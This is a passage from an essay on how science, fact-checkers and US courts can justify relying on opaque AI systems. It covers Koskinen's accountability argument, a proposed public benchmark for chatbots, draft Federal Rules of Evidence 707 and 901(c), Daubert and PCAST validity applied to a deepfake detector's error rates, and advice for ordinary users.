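When a fact-checking organisation makes a mistake, readers know whom to hold responsible. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that science depends on the same kind of accountability. Scientists cannot check most of their colleagues' work, so they have to trust them. She uses the word "trust" only for a relationship with someone who can take responsibility and who could betray that trust. Scientists may use an instrument they don't understand if someone else understands it and takes responsibility for it. Many AI systems are opaque even to the people who built them, so Koskinen concludes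 that these systems break the chain of trust and that reliance on them is blind.

She considers the reply that testing is enough, which is Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism. She agrees that it describes how scientists work with such systems, but objects that it treats trust as mere reliance and leaves out responsibility. She also examines the idea that a scientist and an AI system could form a single extended agent, with the scientist answerable for both. Some versions of this idea require the scientist to be able to notice when something goes wrong. Researchers have made a printed patch that leads image classifiers to label almost any picture a toaster. A scientist would notice if a classifier labeled a seagull a toaster, but might miss a subtler error.

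Koskinen is right that good test results do not by themselves make anyone responsible, but relying on an opaque system is not always "blind". A newsroom that tests a detector each month on clips it filmed itself, and stops using it when it fails, is not relying on it blindly in the sense of using it regardless of how it performs. Its editors can take responsibility for the testing, the decision to publish and a prompt correction without being able to explain the detector's calculations.

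Her argument is harder to answer for value judgements. A person can openly set a detector's balance between missed fakes and false accusations, as Jabarian and Imas propose. But the remaining false accusations may fall mostly on one group of writers, or on videos in one language, without anyone having decided that they should. Editors can find such a pattern if they test for it, but they cannot take responsibility in advance for patterns that nobody has looked for.

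Koskinen's objection applies when someone uses an AI's output as the justification for a claim. She accepts Duede's point that opacity does no harm when scientists use AI to come up with hypotheses and then justify them separately. A fact-checker does the same when they ask an assistant where a photograph might have been taken and then compare it with a satellite image. The objection does apply to a reader who repeats the assistant's answer without checking it.

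### A public benchmark for assistants

Full Fact argues that no independent public-interest body systematically checks whether AI services are accurate, consistent, timely and open about their sources, and it is developing a benchmark to do so. As a fact-checking organisation, Full Fact has an interest in finding that chatbots cannot replace fact-checkers, so it has one more reason to publish every question and answer along with the totals.

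The companies' objections and the gaps in the trial suggest how to design the benchmark. It should report the total number of questions and the exact version of each model, and it should test the apps that people use. It should contain about as many genuine items as fakes, because an assistant that called everything false would do well on a typical fact-checker's list. Reporters would have to ask each question before publishing anything about it, and again afterwards. The early answers show how well the assistant does without a published fact check from Full Fact, and the later ones show how well it finds and reports that check. If the two scores were averaged, an improvement in the later answers could hide a decline in the early ones.

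The benchmark's questions also go out of date. Once a fact check is online, assistants can find it through search and developers can train on it, so the question no longer tests how an assistant handles a new claim. The benchmark would therefore need a steady supply of new cases that people had investigated by other means, with witnesses, original files and visits to the scene.

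## What courts require of machine evidence

Juries often have to rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot check, so American law sets conditions that expert testimony must meet before a jury hears it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever calls the expert must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony

- will help the jury;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
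- comes from reliable principles and methods;
- reliably applies those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

A program's output can reach court without passing this test. Rule 702 applies if an expert uses facial recognition to form an opinion, but it may not apply if the witness only ran the program and knows nothing about how it works. This worries the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the rules, because nobody can cross-examine a program. The committee has proposed a new Rule 707 to address the problem.

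### Proposed Rule 707

The rule first went out for public comment in the Judicial Conference's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025). That version required "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's four requirements whenever a human witness giving the same evidence would have had to meet them. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

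The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some found the exemption for simple instruments vague. The American Association for Justice, a lawyers' association, objected to the rule's breadth, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. By contrast, the Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that the text would let in more unreliable testimony, not less.

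The Justice Department told the committee that the problem had not yet appeared in court, but a federal public defender replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. The defender distinguished between phone-extraction software that only copies a phone's contents, which may need no expert, and software that infers relationships from those contents, which does work an analyst would otherwise do.

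In May 2026 the committee settled on a revised draft for further study. The draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated, so it no longer needs an exemption for simple instruments. It also excludes facts that courts already accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

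Under the note attached to the draft, judges should consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output. They should also consider whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system and whether the opposing party knows enough about how it works.

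If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown it to be reliable. The party can overcome this presumption by having an expert describe the system's training and by producing validation studies that show a low error rate. The committee's position is therefore close to Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism, though it starts from a presumption against opaque systems. That presumption seems sensible in a criminal trial, where it is often the government that offers the output and the defendant who suffers from a mistake.

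Rule 707 has no legal force as of December 2026. In September, the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026), which oversees the drafters, listed it as still under consideration. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project.

### The Daubert factors

Judges who apply Rule 702 still draw on *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. The Court suggested five factors for assessing a scientific method and stressed that they were not a checklist. The table applies them to AI or Not, one of the commercial detectors that Lin and colleagues tested on political material from social media. In this example, a defendant wants the jury to hear that the tool classified a video of her as fake.

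| Factor | AI or Not's verdict on the video |
|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the method? | Yes, on 173 political videos |
| Has it been open to peer review and publication? | The test results are public, but outsiders can rarely examine a commercial detector itself |
| What is its error rate? | It missed 17% of the fakes and flagged 59% of the genuine videos |
| Do standards control its use? | Users can choose which copy to upload and how to read the score |
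| Do specialists generally accept it? | They use detectors, but mostly alongside other evidence |

Unlike many forensic methods that courts have admitted, the tool has a known error rate, but that rate is very high. A judge should consider how high it is, not just whether someone has measured it.

### Valid in general and valid in this case

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed forensic methods such as matching fingerprints and bite marks. Its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, separates two questions that correspond to the last two requirements of Rule 702.

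A method has **foundational validity** if studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with known error rates that are acceptable for its intended use. It has **validity as applied** if the examiner was capable of using it properly, did so in this case, and claims no more for the result than the studies support. The studies must also have used samples relevant to the case.

PCAST found that bite-mark analysis lacked foundational validity. It found that fingerprint analysis was foundationally valid, but that its false positive rate could be as high as one in 306 according to one study and one in 18 according to another. For software that interprets mixed DNA samples, the evidence then available supported its use on mixtures of up to three people, and only if the minor contributor had supplied at least 20% of the DNA. This validated range is precise enough for a judge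 to check whether a sample falls within it.

Accuracy has to be among the requirements because a method can be consistently wrong. If a detector gives a file the same wrong score ten times, that shows only that its results are repeatable. EDRM's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence* compares such a method to someone who keeps hitting the same wrong spot on a target. Scientists would call the method reliable but not valid, whereas lawyers tend to use "reliable" to mean both.

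AI or Not does much better on photographs than on video. The last row of the table assumes that 5% of disputed items are fake, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| | Political images | Political videos |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 88% | 83% |
| Genuine items flagged | 3% | 59% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 28 | 1.4 |
| Chance that a flagged item is fake | 60% | 7% |

For video, the tool fails the test of foundational validity, at least on this kind of material. It may pass for images, but the 3% false-alarm rate comes from wrongly flagging one of 32 genuine pictures, so the true rate could be as high as about 14%. PCAST also used the upper end of the range when it reported the risk of a false fingerprint match. At 14%, the likelihood ratio falls to about 6, and the chance that a flagged picture is fake falls from 60% to 25%. A larger set of genuine pictures would show which figure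 is closer to the true rate.

Even a good result on images would not show that someone had applied the tool properly. The account that posted an error level analysis of *The New York Times*'s photograph from Tehran had misapplied the method by analysing a screenshot. The heatmaps of Erfan Kouchari's photographs were invented, so there was no method to apply.

An expert who followed PCAST's advice would tell the jury the detector's error rates on the tested material most similar to the disputed picture, and explain how the picture differed from that material, rather than say it was "90% likely to be AI".

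Rule 707 would mainly control what the jury hears. Most rules of evidence do not bind judges when they decide preliminary questions, such as whether evidence is admissible. It therefore seems that a judge could consider a detector's score that was too weak to put before a jury, and would have to decide for herself how much weight to give it.

### How a recording gets into evidence

Courts require much less to admit a recording than to admit expert testimony. Under Rule 901, the party offering a video needs only enough evidence that a jury could find the video is what the party claims. Testimony from someone who knows the scene or recognises the people in it is usually enough. The other side can still argue to the jury that the video is fake, so admitting it does not mean the judge has found it genuine.

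Having a witness identify the people in a recording works less well for deepfakes, since the witness would recognise the people in a good fake too. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, told its members about a federal case in Virginia in which the court accepted a witness's testimony as sufficient despite a credible claim that the video was a deepfake. By contrast, a New York appeals court excluded a video as a deepfake that nobody had adequately authenticated. A dissenting judge objected that the majority was in effect requiring parties to prove that every recording is real.

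In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted a video that supposedly showed a witness speaking. Judge Victoria Kolakowski identified it as fake largely by watching it. She noticed that the voice was monotone and disjointed, the face was fuzzy and lacked emotion, and the woman twitched and repeated her expressions every few seconds. The real witness also appeared in an authentic recording. Kolakowski concluded that generative AI had made the video and dismissed the case in September 2025. She refused the plaintiffs' request to reconsider, in which they argued that she had suspected the video was AI-made but had not proved it.

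The faults she described make her conclusion convincing, but a better generator would have left fewer of them. Nothing suggests that judges are better than other people at spotting fakes by eye. A court also won't rule on a fake that nobody suspects. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an informant in Texas gave the government fabricated recordings that led to another person's indictment. The government later dropped the case, and the informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. Nobody has established whether he used AI, and the docket of the dropped case contains no ruling on whether the recordings were authentic.

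### The draft rule on suspected deepfakes

The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for recordings and other items that a party says generative AI has fabricated. It would work in two steps:

1. The challenger must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item is a fabrication. Simply calling it a deepfake is not enough.
2. If the challenger succeeds, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness who recognises the people in it would ordinarily no longer be enough.

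The first step protects genuine recordings from the liar's dividend. Most recordings are real, so an unsupported accusation should barely change anyone's mind, and proving authenticity every time would be expensive. Courts already have some power to stop such accusations. One court refused to let a defendant demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message because he had not connected the demonstration to his case. Another set aside a judgment after the defence lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The people who called Kouchari's photographs fake faced no comparable penalty.

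A Justice Department lawyer asked how anyone could get past the first step if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra answered that circumstances can reveal a fake, such as where on a device it was found. Brinsa reports that Capra has since proposed a list of eight kinds of evidence, including missing metadata, the absence of the original file, gaps in the record of who held it, and independent evidence that contradicts the recording. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the recording. Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, had the opposite concern, that a defendant might get past the first step too easily by swearing that he was not the person in the video.

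The committee has not adopted the draft, partly because few courts have faced the problem. Only 15 of the 931 federal trial judges who responded to a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge. The survey counted challenges rather than fakes, so it is weak evidence of how many fakes were admitted. Several members also argued that judges have handled forged signatures and edited photographs for years under the existing rules. Furman replied that deepfakes are easier to make, harder to detect and more persuasive to a jury.

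On 15 October 2026 the committee heard from technical experts. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) also covers her warning. Anderson works on systems that record where content came from, which OpenAI could offer if detection fails, but her prediction also counts against detection technology that OpenAI might otherwise want to sell. Like Rule 707, the draft still has no legal force.

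### Fakes that no inspection can expose

Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026), in *Deepest Fakes*, an article in the *George Washington Law Review*, start by assuming that Anderson is right. They call a fake "deepest" if it costs nothing to make and is indistinguishable from an authentic recording in every respect. They criticise earlier proposals for relying on experts or software to find flaws that future fakes may not have.

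The argument against depending on detectors is sound. If nothing in a file distinguishes a fake from a genuine recording, any detector will flag both equally often, so its likelihood ratio is 1. All the evidence about whether a recording is genuine must then come from outside the file.

Diamantis and colleagues are nonetheless optimistic, because courts have always dealt with evidence that is easy to falsify, above all spoken testimony. Courts manage this by letting each side challenge the other's evidence and by giving jurors the context they need to judge it. On this view, jurors would treat a video more like a witness's statement, asking who made it, how it reached the court and what else supports it. Diamantis and colleagues predict that jurors will become more astute as they learn not to trust recordings automatically.

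Jurors would be judging the context, so people's poor ability to spot fakes by eye does not refute this argument. A stronger objection is that context can be fabricated too. If fakes cost nothing, a liar can produce a second camera angle and a chain of messages about the filming. Jurors would then need evidence that the liar could not have generated, such as a phone that the police seized before the dispute began or a witness with no connection to either side. Poor litigants may also struggle to bring the challenges that the process depends on.

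The article also gives no reason to discard detectors while they still work. Pangram missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewritten abstracts, but its flags were still strong evidence of AI use. A video detector could decline in the same way. Courts should therefore stop accepting clean results as proof of authenticity long before they stop accepting flags as evidence of AI use, provided someone keeps measuring the false positive rate.

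### What others could do for ordinary users

Someone who sees a shocking video on a phone has no judge to exclude it, no opposing lawyer to look for its weaknesses and no budget for an expert. Courts may take months over a question the viewer wants to settle in a minute. A viewer who tried to apply Rule 702 to everything online would believe hardly any of it.

Jurors, like users of AI, do not run validation studies. Other people do most of the work of checking machine evidence for them, and could also meet several of the requirements in the draft of Rule 707 on behalf of users.

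| What a court would look for | Who could provide it | What the user would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Validation in similar circumstances | Independent testers who publish error rates for each type of file | Check that the file is of a type they tested |
| Evaluation by outsiders | Companies that give researchers access to their tools | Choose a tool that outsiders have tested |
| Results that others can reproduce | Companies that keep old versions and logs | Note the date and version |
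| Notice and a chance to respond | Platforms and institutions that act on a verdict | Look for a response before believing it |

The hardest judgement to delegate is whether a method is valid for a particular file. A detector could measure a clip's resolution and compression and give no score if they fall outside its validated range. But it often could not detect that someone had filmed the clip from another screen, or that a longer version existed. The person who received the clip may know these things or be able to ask the sender.

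An opponent with a strong motive to find mistakes is also hard to replace. Online, that opponent is often the person whose work someone has called fake, and platforms could show that person's reply wherever they show the accusation. Universities have even less excuse for leaving out the reply, because they know whom they are accusing and have time to hear the answer. Draft Rule 707 would have judges consider whether the other side had enough information about how and why a system works. Australian Catholic University sent a student his own essay without the highlighting, which gave him nothing to challenge.

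Ordinary users have one advantage over judges: they can usually leave a question open. A judge has to admit or exclude a recording, but a person who is unsure about a video can decline to share it and wait a day without losing much. Waiting is sometimes dangerous, for example when the video shows a fire approaching the user's street. The user should then probably leave at once, even though no court would accept the video as proof of the fire.
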